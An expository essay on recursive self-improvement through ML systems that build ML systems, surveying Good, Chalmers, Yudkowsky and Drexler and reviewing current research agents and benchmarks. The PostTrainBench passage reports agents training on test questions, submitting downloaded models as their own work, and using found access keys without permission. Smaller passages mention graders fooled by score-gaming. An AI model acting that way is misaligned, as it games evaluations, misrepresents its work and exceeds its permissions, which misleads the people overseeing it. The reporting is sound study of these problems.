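# Recursive self-improvement through narrow machine learning systems that build machine learning systems

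## The scenario and the background it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to an AI system raise its ability to produce further improvements. The best-known accounts of it begin with a machine that outdoes people at everything. A narrower scenario begins with a machine that is good at one job, building machine learning systems. It helps its makers build a better system of the same sort, which helps them build the next, and the machines do more of the work each round. The early rounds don't require broader abilities, such as being able to run a company or win an argument.

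Machine learning is the branch of AI in which people write a procedure that adjusts a program's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the program does well on examples, instead of writing the program's rules themselves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are made this way. A research system is an AI system that people use to design, train or improve machine learning systems. Most of today's research systems are general language models that companies use for research, so the word "narrow" needs some care. Recursive self-improvement has already begun, at least in a weak sense. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose contributors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

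### How people build a machine learning system

Suppose a team that trains language models thinks a model might learn more from the same amount of computation if it saw the cleanest text last, instead of mixed evenly through the rest. An engineer changes the training program so that it can order the text. Someone then assembles the data by collecting text, removing duplicates and sorting what remains by quality.

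Next, the team trains two small models with the same amount of computation, one with the old order and one with the new, and compares their loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. The model gives every possible next word a probability *p*, and the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the words that actually came next. The loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the model gave it one tenth. The team repeats the comparison at several sizes and extrapolates to larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

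If the gain seems to hold, the team combines the change with many others in one large training run on thousands of chips. Chan and colleagues note that such runs can take three months or more. The team usually then trains the model further on particular tasks. Next, it evaluates the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and people probe the model for faults the benchmarks miss.

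A program can score some of these steps without a person's help, and others hardly at all.

| Step | Score a machine can compute | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | None until later steps produce results | Whether the question is worth the computing time |
| Code | Whether it runs, passes its tests, and how fast | Whether it does what the idea called for |
| Data | Size, duplication, effect on a small model's loss | What the collection lacks |
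| Small experiments | Loss or accuracy on a fixed budget | Whether the gain will survive at full size |
| Large training run | Loss throughout the run | Which changes to include, and when to stop |
| Evaluation | Share of benchmark problems solved | Whether the benchmark measures anything people want |

AI research has many measured targets, which are goals that a program can score automatically. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. A research system can use scores to try many changes and keep the ones that help, and its makers can also train it on the record of which attempts succeeded. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of training. Biology offers fewer such opportunities because its feedback tends to be slower, noisier and more expensive.

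The top row of the table poses the most difficulty. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from companies, government and universities. They divide the work of AI research into four levels, from bottom to top: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and strategy and leadership. They knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for conducting experiments, and none for the top two levels. They suggest that testers could measure ideation by asking a system to find ways to lower another model's training loss. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, picks out three skills to track: replicating published results, chaining techniques together to solve technical problems, and optimizing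 AI systems. The obvious way to score replication is by whether the system matches the published figure, and optimization by whether it beats an existing running time.

Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about what to make of this. Some expected that automating the easy parts would speed up the whole field enough to overcome the hard parts soon afterwards. Others thought the tasks machines were taking on differed in kind from the rest because they were unusually easy to specify and grade, so quick progress on them would only bring the field to the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues doubted that early evidence could settle the matter, because each side can explain away observations that seem to count against it. For example, if machines still can't do a task, one observer may see a permanent bottleneck where another sees a future source of growth.

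### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected it to be built by 2000.

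In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rewrote the argument as a set of premises to see where it could fail. The argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the chain of successors can continue forever with little total improvement. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, those gains level off at about 21% above the starting point.

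Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superhuman and doesn't cover how to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, started with a "seed AI", a system well below human ability that its programmers design from the outset to understand and modify itself. At first the programmers do nearly all the improving. Once the AI has reworked a part of itself, the quality of that part depends partly on the AI's ability, so a later gain in ability can lead to a better version of that part too. Yudkowsky contrasted a seed AI, where the system making the improvements would itself get better, with human culture, where knowledge accumulated at an accelerating rate while the brains producing it stayed much the same.

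Skill at rewriting code does not suffice for this. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, makes a large number of improvements, exhausts the ones it can find and stops. Applied to its own code it becomes a faster compiler that finds the same improvements as before. Yudkowsky concluded that a seed AI would need a fair degree of general intelligence before self-improvement amounted to much, and that self-improvement was no cheap route to that intelligence. (In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2006) dated this account to 2002 and added that many of the opinions in it had since changed.)

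Good and Yudkowsky both had a single machine in mind. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler instead described improvement spread across many separate systems. He observed that the tasks open to automation include those of AI research, so AI technology could come to improve itself without any one agent rewriting itself. This is much closer to how laboratories work now. For example, a model that speeds up the testing of training methods contributes to its successor without changing its own parameters.

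Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, argued that AI could begin to speed up its own development long before any machine surpasses people at everything. GPT-4 could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help to find bugs, and several machine learning researchers Cotra knew were giving it simple tasks. One of them put off coding work for six hours when ChatGPT went down. If this help makes the next model a little easier to build, and researchers can delegate more to that model, then each round gives a bigger boost than the last. Cotra therefore thought the popular picture too all-or-nothing, since it has people doing all the research at a steady pace until a superintelligence takes over all of it and progress suddenly accelerates. The argument relied on a few anecdotes, and Cotra left open how much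 of the acceleration would come before machines took over all the research and how much after.

### The premise that the narrow version drops

Good uses the machine's general intellectual superiority only to establish that it is better than people at designing machines, since design is an intellectual activity. The rest of his argument depends on design skill alone, so it would work equally well for a machine that lacked the other abilities. The narrow version keeps the premise that the machine is better than people at designing machines.

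Chalmers states the argument formally in terms of a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, then G explodes, barring disasters or a decision to stop. Intelligence is one candidate for G. Programming ability is another, and Chalmers finds it "not unreasonable" to think that better programmers could build better programmers. The process could even start with a system far less capable than people overall, if it could produce a better successor and that successor could do the same, though Chalmers thought it not obvious that any such system would exist.

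Cotra's account relaxes the requirement further, because people are still involved in the research. A system that is worse than its makers at most of the work can still speed them up by doing the rest.

Good's explosion ends in machines that are better at everything because it starts with a machine that is better at everything. The narrow version doesn't start with such a machine, so an explosion in the ability to train models on a measured target might or might not improve the abilities that most people care about, such as doing science or making weapons. In Chalmers's terms, the ability to train models is G, and these other abilities are H, a second set of capacities that grow only as far as they correlate with G.

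### Software is the faster loop

AI systems improve through better software and through more and better chips. Chan and colleagues count as software the data, algorithms, code and working methods used to build AI. Hardware is the quality and quantity of the computing machinery. Feedback can occur through either, and it has long occurred through hardware, because better chips power the tools used to design the next ones.

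One early calculation of a runaway loop, which Chalmers traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, was about hardware. If human-level AIs design processors, and two years of their work doubles processing speed, then on the new processors they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, comes to four years, by which time speed has grown beyond any limit. Infinite speed is physically impossible. The calculation also treats design as the only source of delay, but new chips have to be manufactured and installed in data centres, and the construction and manufacturing take years however fast the designers think.

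Software improvements mostly avoid that wait, because developers can run an improved research system almost immediately on chips they already own. This is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, in which software improvements alone would dramatically accelerate AI progress. Training could still slow the loop. If every round needed a new three-month training run, there could be only four rounds a year, however quickly new ideas came. Laboratories can partly avoid this delay by training an existing model further or by finding faster ways to train, but nobody knows how much time these methods could save.

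Some software gains make a system more capable, while others raise algorithmic efficiency, so that the same performance takes less computation. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, and software explains a substantial part. Efficiency gains contribute to the feedback loop because a laboratory that halves the computation each copy of its research system needs can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether such gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

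### Two quantities that could overshadow the loop

A loop of this kind could exist without setting the pace of progress, because early on humans do far more of the research than the system does. If a laboratory has a hundred researchers and a system that does the work of two more, doubling the system's output raises the total from 102 to 104, or about 2%. Hiring five people would add more. Under these conditions, AI research grows mainly because its staff and budgets grow.

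Later the comparison shifts, because people can copy a machine. Solomonoff discussed a fast-growing population of artificial AI researchers as early as 1985. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's, the chips of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. At that scale, the number of ideas that machines propose, implement and test may matter more than any gain in the system's skill. If one attempt in a thousand yields a usable improvement, doubling the number of attempts does as much as raising the success rate to two in a thousand, at least until the attempts begin to duplicate one another. How far more attempts can make up for less skill depends a good deal on the cost of each test, which is low for a small experiment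 and enormous for a full training run.

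## What makes a research system narrow

People use the word "narrow" for at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. For example, a chess program is narrow in a different way from a chatbot's language model that a laboratory is using to debug training code.

A system is narrow in training if it learned from specialised data, such as records of chess games. It is narrow in ability if it does badly outside its own field. It is narrow in objective if success means doing well on a single measured target, and narrow in use if people use it for only one job, whatever else it could do.

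*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, gives the traditional definition of narrow AI, which combines several properties: the system is trained for one task or a few, needs retraining for anything new, and has a small scope of capability. Language models don't fit this definition. Some people have called them narrow because their main training has one objective, predicting the next word. The essay calls this misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different capabilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general.

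*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead measures narrowness by how many times people have to adapt a system to each new setting. By this measure, most large language models are narrow, since somebody has to write the prompts or retrain the model. This is closer to a measure of autonomy than of breadth, so a system with broad knowledge can still score badly.

Narrow ability doesn't always come from narrow training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent systems in any field are now general ones, and that most specialists are general models fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on data from one field. In a toy experiment that partly explains this, they trained small networks to report whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. The easy versions of the task covered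 four positions each, and the hard version covered all sixteen at once. When the training data included both the easy and hard versions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples, compared with none of 40 when the data contained only the hard version. The likely reason is that networks with mixed data could solve the easy parts first and then combine the answers.

Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text. So the experiment shows only that some narrow skills need broad training. Removing skills from a general network after training is also hard. When the researchers deleted neurons to keep one skill and remove another, a little retraining often partly restored the unwanted skill, although a training penalty that pushed each skill into fewer neurons helped.

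### Four research systems compared

An architecture search program is narrow in all four senses. It trains and scores different designs for a neural network, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Its only information is which designs scored well. Drexler (2019) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people have to define the set of designs it may search.

In a program-evolving search, a language model proposes changes to a piece of code, a script runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. The language model learned from many kinds of text and can do other tasks, such as writing a letter, but the search uses it only to change code and works only where a script can compute a score.

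Some developers train a model specifically for machine learning engineering. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained general language models from the Qwen3 family on 848 invented machine learning tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards attempts according to how they turn out. An attempt earned 0.1 points for laying out its reasoning in the right format, 0.3 for producing a valid output file, and up to 0.6 for passing a series of performance thresholds. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *ML-Agent* with only nine tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained its models on recordings of GPT-5, a general model, working on machine learning problems. In all these cases, the narrow training followed broad training. It is unclear how narrow this leaves the model's abilities, since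 the main results of Zhou and colleagues come from machine learning competitions, which don't test whether the model has lost skill in other areas.

In the most common arrangement, people assign a general model to research. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), for example, used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, without specialising them. (An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps.) The agents fine-tuned other models in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. They chose the training data and could adjust a few settings, such as the learning rate, within fixed limits.

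| System | Training | Ability | Objective | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search program | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Program-evolving search | Broad | Broad model, but only scored problems | Narrow | Narrow |
| Model trained for machine learning engineering | Broad, then narrow | Unclear | Narrow in the last stage | Narrow |
| General model assigned to research | Broad | Broad | Depends on the assignment | Narrow |

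Only the architecture search program is clearly narrow in ability. People who say that narrow systems are already speeding up AI research are mostly talking about narrow use. We therefore can't tell from existing systems whether a system with narrow abilities could do the research, and the arguments about it depend on what the research is like.

### Whether the research is a narrow skill

*AI Specialized in ML Training Could Create ASI*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, argues that AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, so a system equally specialised in AI development should be enough to create artificial superintelligence (ASI). It also asks why DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, had not built that system instead. A good answer depends on how far machine learning research resembles Go. The argument for a resemblance is that the work is digital, its results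 come with scores, its steps are short, and records of it are plentiful.

The digital premise is roughly true, but it doesn't single out research, because accountants and lawyers also do much of their work on a computer. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of a researcher's tasks depend on acting independently, handling images as well as text, and staying coherent over long stretches of work, rather than on solving reasoning puzzles. A system with those abilities could do most other jobs too, so on this view research would be fully automated at about the same time as nearly everything else. *AI development as the first fully-automated job* gives reasons to expect research to be automated first anyway. Data on other occupations will come in slowly, and workers there may stall to protect their jobs, whereas AI developers automate as much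 of their own work as they can. But developers could do this with a very general system, so the argument supports research being automated first without showing that the system would be narrow.

The premise about scores matters more. The AI researcher Karpathy says that older software automated work people could spell out as rules, while machine learning automates work for which they can specify an objective, such as accuracy. Much of machine learning research has such an objective, but some of it doesn't. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from real research problems, includes only experiments with objective metrics, because judging other research often takes experts, and it is hard to find enough of them.

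Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter essay, argues that the scored parts of the work, such as lowering the loss, no longer limited training, and that researchers made progress by exploring data and following hunches. Its example is Tülu 3, a language model whose developers found that a small dataset for teaching it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. The essay calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by improving a score step by step. A reader replied that laboratories can check whether an insight improved performance, at least at small scale, and reward a model for producing such insights. The Tülu example seems to me to support both sides, since the gain in mathematics did show up in a score, but no score had led the developers to try that dataset.

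Scores can also be misleading. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs. A system that trains on such scores improves more at passing the grader than at doing the work.

Short steps matter because a system that learns by trial and error can learn only as fast as results come back. An ordinary software test takes seconds. Zhou and colleagues found that one run of code on standard machine learning competition tasks took an average of 196 seconds, which made reinforcement learning on them impractical. They instead trained models on invented tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each, where a run took 14 seconds. After this training, their largest model won medals in six of 22 real competitions, up from three, though that is a small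 sample. Developers can therefore shorten the steps, but a research project still requires many of them in sequence. When Zhou and colleagues allowed a version of that model more turns on each task, its results improved up to 30 turns and then got worse. The history of its work had become longer than the amount of text it could take in, and it often got stuck repeating itself. It was a small model by current standards, but this is the kind of failure Epoch AI has in mind.

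Reed argues that code is an unusual kind of record because the text is the work itself. Most writing about negotiation or running a company only describes the work from outside. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* adds that laboratories can record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. Imitation has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained models on recordings of a stronger model solving 60 tasks, and the models at the two smaller sizes won no more medals than before. *ML-AutoResearch* used recordings from 555 task environments and found gains at every size, though they were uneven across tasks, so 60 tasks may have been too few. A larger collection would still leave out the ideas a researcher dismissed before typing anything.

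The most serious objection to all four premises is that they fit running experiments better than the rest of research. Clark describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking whether the results make sense. Choosing and checking may need general ability, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that current agents lack the creativity and judgement for open-ended work. How broad a research system's abilities must be probably depends on what it builds. A system that builds chess programs can judge them by which ones win, while one that builds medical chatbots has to recognise a good medical answer or rely on a benchmark written by somebody with medical knowledge. The argument for a narrow research system is therefore strongest where it builds something narrow, or where people still supply the questions and the judgement.

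### Drexler's AI services

Drexler's 2019 report avoids much of this dispute by treating research as work divided among many systems. Its basic unit is the service, a task, such as translating a document, that a system performs for a client within limits on time and resources. Developing a new service is also a set of services, including interpreting what the client wants, suggesting designs, building and testing them, and upgrading the product once people use it. Drexler calls the eventual result comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that can supply any service on demand, including the development of new services.

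AI research is one of the tasks such services would gradually take over, and its parts are only loosely connected. Drexler lists training algorithms, benchmarks, architecture search and chip design, and argues that none requires competence at everything. He expected people to keep defining search spaces and supplying the fundamental innovations for some time, while even quite narrow automation sped up the testing of their ideas.

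Drexler also separates the systems that do development from the systems they produce. A translation program, for example, does not need the ability to develop AI. Developers can pool the experience of many copies of a product, such as the millions of miles that self-driving cars drive each day, and use it to build one improved version for all of them. Each released version can stay fixed while it is in use. A system with a limited task can still have broad knowledge. A translation program may benefit from knowing history and chemistry even if it only translates. In the terms used above, Drexler's services are narrow in objective and use, and some of them are broad in training.

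In a more recent essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler says recursive improvement has begun. His example is the calculus needed to train neural networks, which researchers once worked out by hand for each type of network. Software such as Theano automated it, which opened the field to many more people and helped start the growth of deep learning. Toner and colleagues mention observers who find today's AI research tools about as mundane as spreadsheets replacing paper. This is compatible with Drexler's view, because he thinks recursive improvement consists of mundane tools that make it easier to build the next ones. He still holds that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", since coordinating tools is itself a task. But he now grants that language models are general in a more integrated way, and that they can understand tasks, review results and use other tools in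 roles much like a person's.

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the 2019 report with Drexler, doubted that the work would divide so neatly. He wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote the critique, and that he could not see how separate services would share that job. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is cheaper to build them once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

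The economics have since favoured Ngo's view. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, illustrates why with invented figures. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will automate the economy slowly. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, they will go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. The post still predicts specialised systems, because a general model costs more to run and companies will want to compress it for routine work. On this account, a research system with narrow abilities would tend to come after a general one, as a cheaper version of it, which is the opposite of the order in the forum post about AlphaGo. This objection weakens Drexler's expectation that the individual systems would be narrow more than it weakens his view that improvement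 would be spread over many loosely connected activities.

### What the improvement improves

Drexler remarked that "self" improvement doesn't happen anywhere in his model. Other people also use the term loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff using chatbots for snippets of code, and later agents that could write whole files, to help build later models. This work improves the successor without changing the model that writes the code.

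In other cases, only a component of the system improves. Many research systems consist of a language model and a scaffold, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, groups methods by whether they change the model or the scaffold, and then by which part of the scaffold they change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) represents such a system as a pair (*W*, *C*), where *W* is the model's fixed parameters and *C* is the code that the system may rewrite. It assumes that each model sets a ceiling on quality, *V\**(*W*), that no scaffold can exceed. A system that rewrites only *C* can improve up to that ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires changing the model. According to the paper, a system with a fixed model will not necessarily level off early, because new code can widen the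 range of programs it can reach.

The improvement can also go to something unrelated to the research system. The agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) fine-tune other models. They retain the history of earlier rounds, but their own parameters do not change. The process becomes recursive only if the better model later takes over some of the research. One of the practice tasks that Zhou and colleagues describe is to classify photographs of damaged roads. A system that builds a better classifier for this task does not become better at research.

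## Systems that improve a measured target, and systems that improve themselves

Most of the research systems built so far run the same loop. The system proposes a change to machine learning code, a program applies the change and runs the result, and a scoring script returns a number. If the number is better than before, the system keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards it and tries another. The systems differ in what proposes the changes, in how long a run takes, and above all in what the score measures.

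### Architecture search and AlphaEvolve

Zoph and Le, two researchers at Google, used this loop to design the layout of neural networks in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their controller, itself a neural network, writes out a design as a sequence of choices about each layer. A program then builds the network, trains it, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training.

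The controller learns from that accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that the controller gave to a design, *R* the accuracy the design reached, and *b* a running average of earlier accuracies. The training procedure moves the controller's parameters in the direction that raises ln *p*, by an amount proportional to *R* − *b*, so designs become more likely if they do better than the average and less likely if they do worse. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the search used 800 GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, for two weeks. Those roughly 270,000 GPU-hours produced networks that were competitive on two standard benchmarks, one of small photographs and one of text. Later methods reduced the computation by letting candidate designs share trained parameters, so that each new design didn't have to be trained from scratch.

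The controller got better at its job because its own parameters changed. But the models it designed classified photographs or predicted text, and none of them replaced the controller.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves a population of programs by having a language model rewrite the better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user normally supplies the script that scores the programs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists applications in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels, which are short programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices.

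That last application fed back into AlphaEvolve itself, which runs on Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. At that rate, a three-month training run finishes about a day early. The speedup made the next model slightly faster to train but no better at proposing programs.

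### Training small language models

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, has a general coding agent run the loop. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, and each run lasts five minutes on one GPU, so an agent can complete about a hundred runs overnight. The score is bits per byte, a version of the loss that measures how many binary digits the model would need, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* described the release as the beginning of language models training smaller ones entirely on their own. Several dozen people then pooled hundreds of agents to lower the score further, in a project called autoresearch@home.

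The company Recursive used their best solution as a baseline. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once, keeps useful results from earlier experiments, combines promising branches, and checks each gain for cheating and luck before accepting it. Recursive tested the system on three targets.

| Target | Score | Previous best | Recursive's system |
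|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, five minutes of training | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds needed to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench, 235 GPU kernels | Closeness to the hardware's limit, with the estimated optimum at 1 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

For the first comparison, Recursive removed minor score-gaming from the community's solution before measuring it, and averaged results over ten runs with different random starting points. The community's solution needs about 1.3 times as much training as the new one to reach the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. One of the largest of the new solution's many changes gave the model extra memory for short stretches of text, built from pairs and triples of neighbouring word pieces, according to a summary of Recursive's talk at the AI Engineer conference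 (2026).

The speedrun gain is under 3%, but people had already set 83 records on that target, and Recursive says its gain is at least as large as recent human gains. The company chose all three targets because they have clear scores, little random variation and evaluators that are hard to cheat, so these results come from about the most favourable conditions AI research offers.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives an idea of how much computing time such gains take. The company let Codex and Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun where they could change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters) and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of GPU time, the best solution reached the target loss in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

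Nobody knows how much of this would help with large models. Prime Intellect, which covers 153 runs by 18 models in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, says it has no strong conviction that speedrun methods scale. Some have scaled, though. Muon, an optimizer that people contributed to the speedrun, was used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

Agents seem to find fewer ideas of that kind. On Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, a research task that took people months, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of the human progress. They did so mostly by tuning numerical settings, which random search can also do well. Agents can still set new records, because an agent that starts from the human record already has every idea in it and needs only a small adjustment to beat it.

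The best evidence on the other side is a second experiment by Recursive. Its system started from an unoptimized model at 1.059 bits per byte and reached 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive cautions that the language models inside its system may already have contained knowledge of the public techniques, so the result doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them.

### Post-training a language model

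Developers usually follow the main training run with post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do this work. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and has to find the data, choose a method and run the training. The full test pairs each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and health.

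The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. The developers had the advantage of no ten-hour limit, but they had to make one model that was good at many tasks, while the agent could train each model for a single benchmark. Agents sometimes beat the developers on individual benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a benchmark of using software tools, higher than the official version.

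Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. Others found access keys for commercial models and used them without permission to generate training data. A downloaded model can score very well, but its score is not evidence that the agent is skilled at post-training.

These figures come from agents of early 2026, which are now several model generations old. Developers have since tried to raise scores on this benchmark by improving the scaffold. For example, *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares its method with AutoTrainess, which builds human training expertise into the agent's tools. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training.

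### OpenMLE, a model trained for the loop

OpenMLE applies the same idea to machine learning engineering more generally. *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail the practice tasks, training method and search procedure that the team built and used to turn a general language model into a specialist, also called Frontis-MA1.

The collection holds 5,758 tasks, mostly adapted from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In one, the model has to write a program that learns to recognise brain tumours in scans. The model gets a description, some training data and the test inputs, and a script compares the program's predictions with the hidden answers. In about 87% of the tasks, the program has to predict a category or a number. The developers left out Kaggle competitions that appear in MLE-Bench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing.

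Frontis-MA1 learns four operations. Draft writes a complete program from the task description. Improve revises one working program. Debug repairs a program that crashed or scored nothing, and Crossover combines two programs into a third. Separate search software decides which operation to use next and on which program, so the model never has to manage a whole project, and the same four operations can work with different search software. Each call to Frontis-MA1 includes only a short selection from the history.

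Training began with imitation. Another model, GLM-4.7, wrote most of the example programs. The developers ran them all and kept 17,245, taking at most four high-scoring programs per task from each round of collection. They also had GLM-4.7 carry out full searches, and took 9,014 single steps from them. A step qualified only if its branch ended in a medal-level program and another language model judged that the final program still depended on that step. For example, a bug fix that later steps relied on would qualify, but a speedup gained by training for less time would not. Of all the examples, 74% were Drafts and under 3% were Crossovers.

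Reinforcement learning then trained Frontis-MA1 to perform the operations on the tasks. The model usually wrote 16 programs for each request and received rewards based on the programs' scores. This training raised two problems.

The first was scale, because scores on different tasks aren't comparable and the good programs on a single task often have similar scores. The developers therefore rescaled the rewards to the range of scores the model had reached. The top of the range is the best score so far, and the bottom is the 16th best score minus a quarter of the gap between the two. For example, if the best score is 0.90 and the 16th best is 0.86, the bottom is 0.85. In the simplest version of the formula, a program scoring 0.89 then gets a reward of 0.8 and one scoring 0.86 gets 0.2, whereas their rewards would be nearly equal on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

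The other problem was that a search submits only its best program, so a model that reliably writes mediocre ones is of little use. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) ran into this when training a model to propose research ideas. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward but not the best result, because the model settled on simple ideas. Yang and colleagues concentrated the training signal on the top of each group. Apart from some technical corrections, a program with reward *r* gets the weight

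*A* = exp(*βr*) / *M* − 1,

where *M* is the average of exp(*βr*) over the other programs in the group, and *β* controls how strongly the best program dominates. A positive weight makes similar programs more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Take *β* = 5 and three programs with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Their weights are about 4.2, −0.3 and −1.0. The runner-up comes close to the winner and training still discourages it.

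When the trained model works on a new task, the search software, OpenMLE-Evo, records the result of every program and chooses which one to develop further. It considers the program's score, how much the program improved on its parent, and how rarely the search has tried that kind of method. In a task about detecting whale calls, one program ranked sixth by score but first by improvement. Considering improvement and rarity as well as score raised its chance of selection from 10% to 17%. The search selected it, and the revised version scored higher than every program in the group.

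Most attempts at improvement still fail. In a direct comparison of 66 runs each, about 9% of Improve operations (72 of 769) produced a new best program under OpenMLE-Evo, compared with about 5% (44 of 931) under the older search procedure it is based on.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions. A program earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human entrants. Each OpenMLE run had 12 hours per competition on one consumer graphics card. The "Max" version of the search adds general lessons from other public competitions and runs several experiments in parallel, using the same total amount of computing.

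| Model | Scaffold | Share of competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, before the training | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4% |
| GLM-4.7, the main source of examples | OpenMLE-Evo | 51.5% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | Older search procedure | 53.0% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.2% |
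| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.7% |

The training added 21 percentage points with the search held fixed, and the same method added 18 points to a second, slightly smaller model. The effect is large and hard to attribute to luck. Frontis-MA1 also did better than GLM-4.7, which had supplied most of its examples, so it probably gained something from its own practice.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is much weaker because the lead is only 3 points, Frontis-MA1's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and GPT-5.5 ran only once. A strong result on this benchmark also doesn't require a specialised model. Two other systems scored 80.3% with the general model Gemini 3 Pro in a specialised scaffold, though they used more powerful chips.

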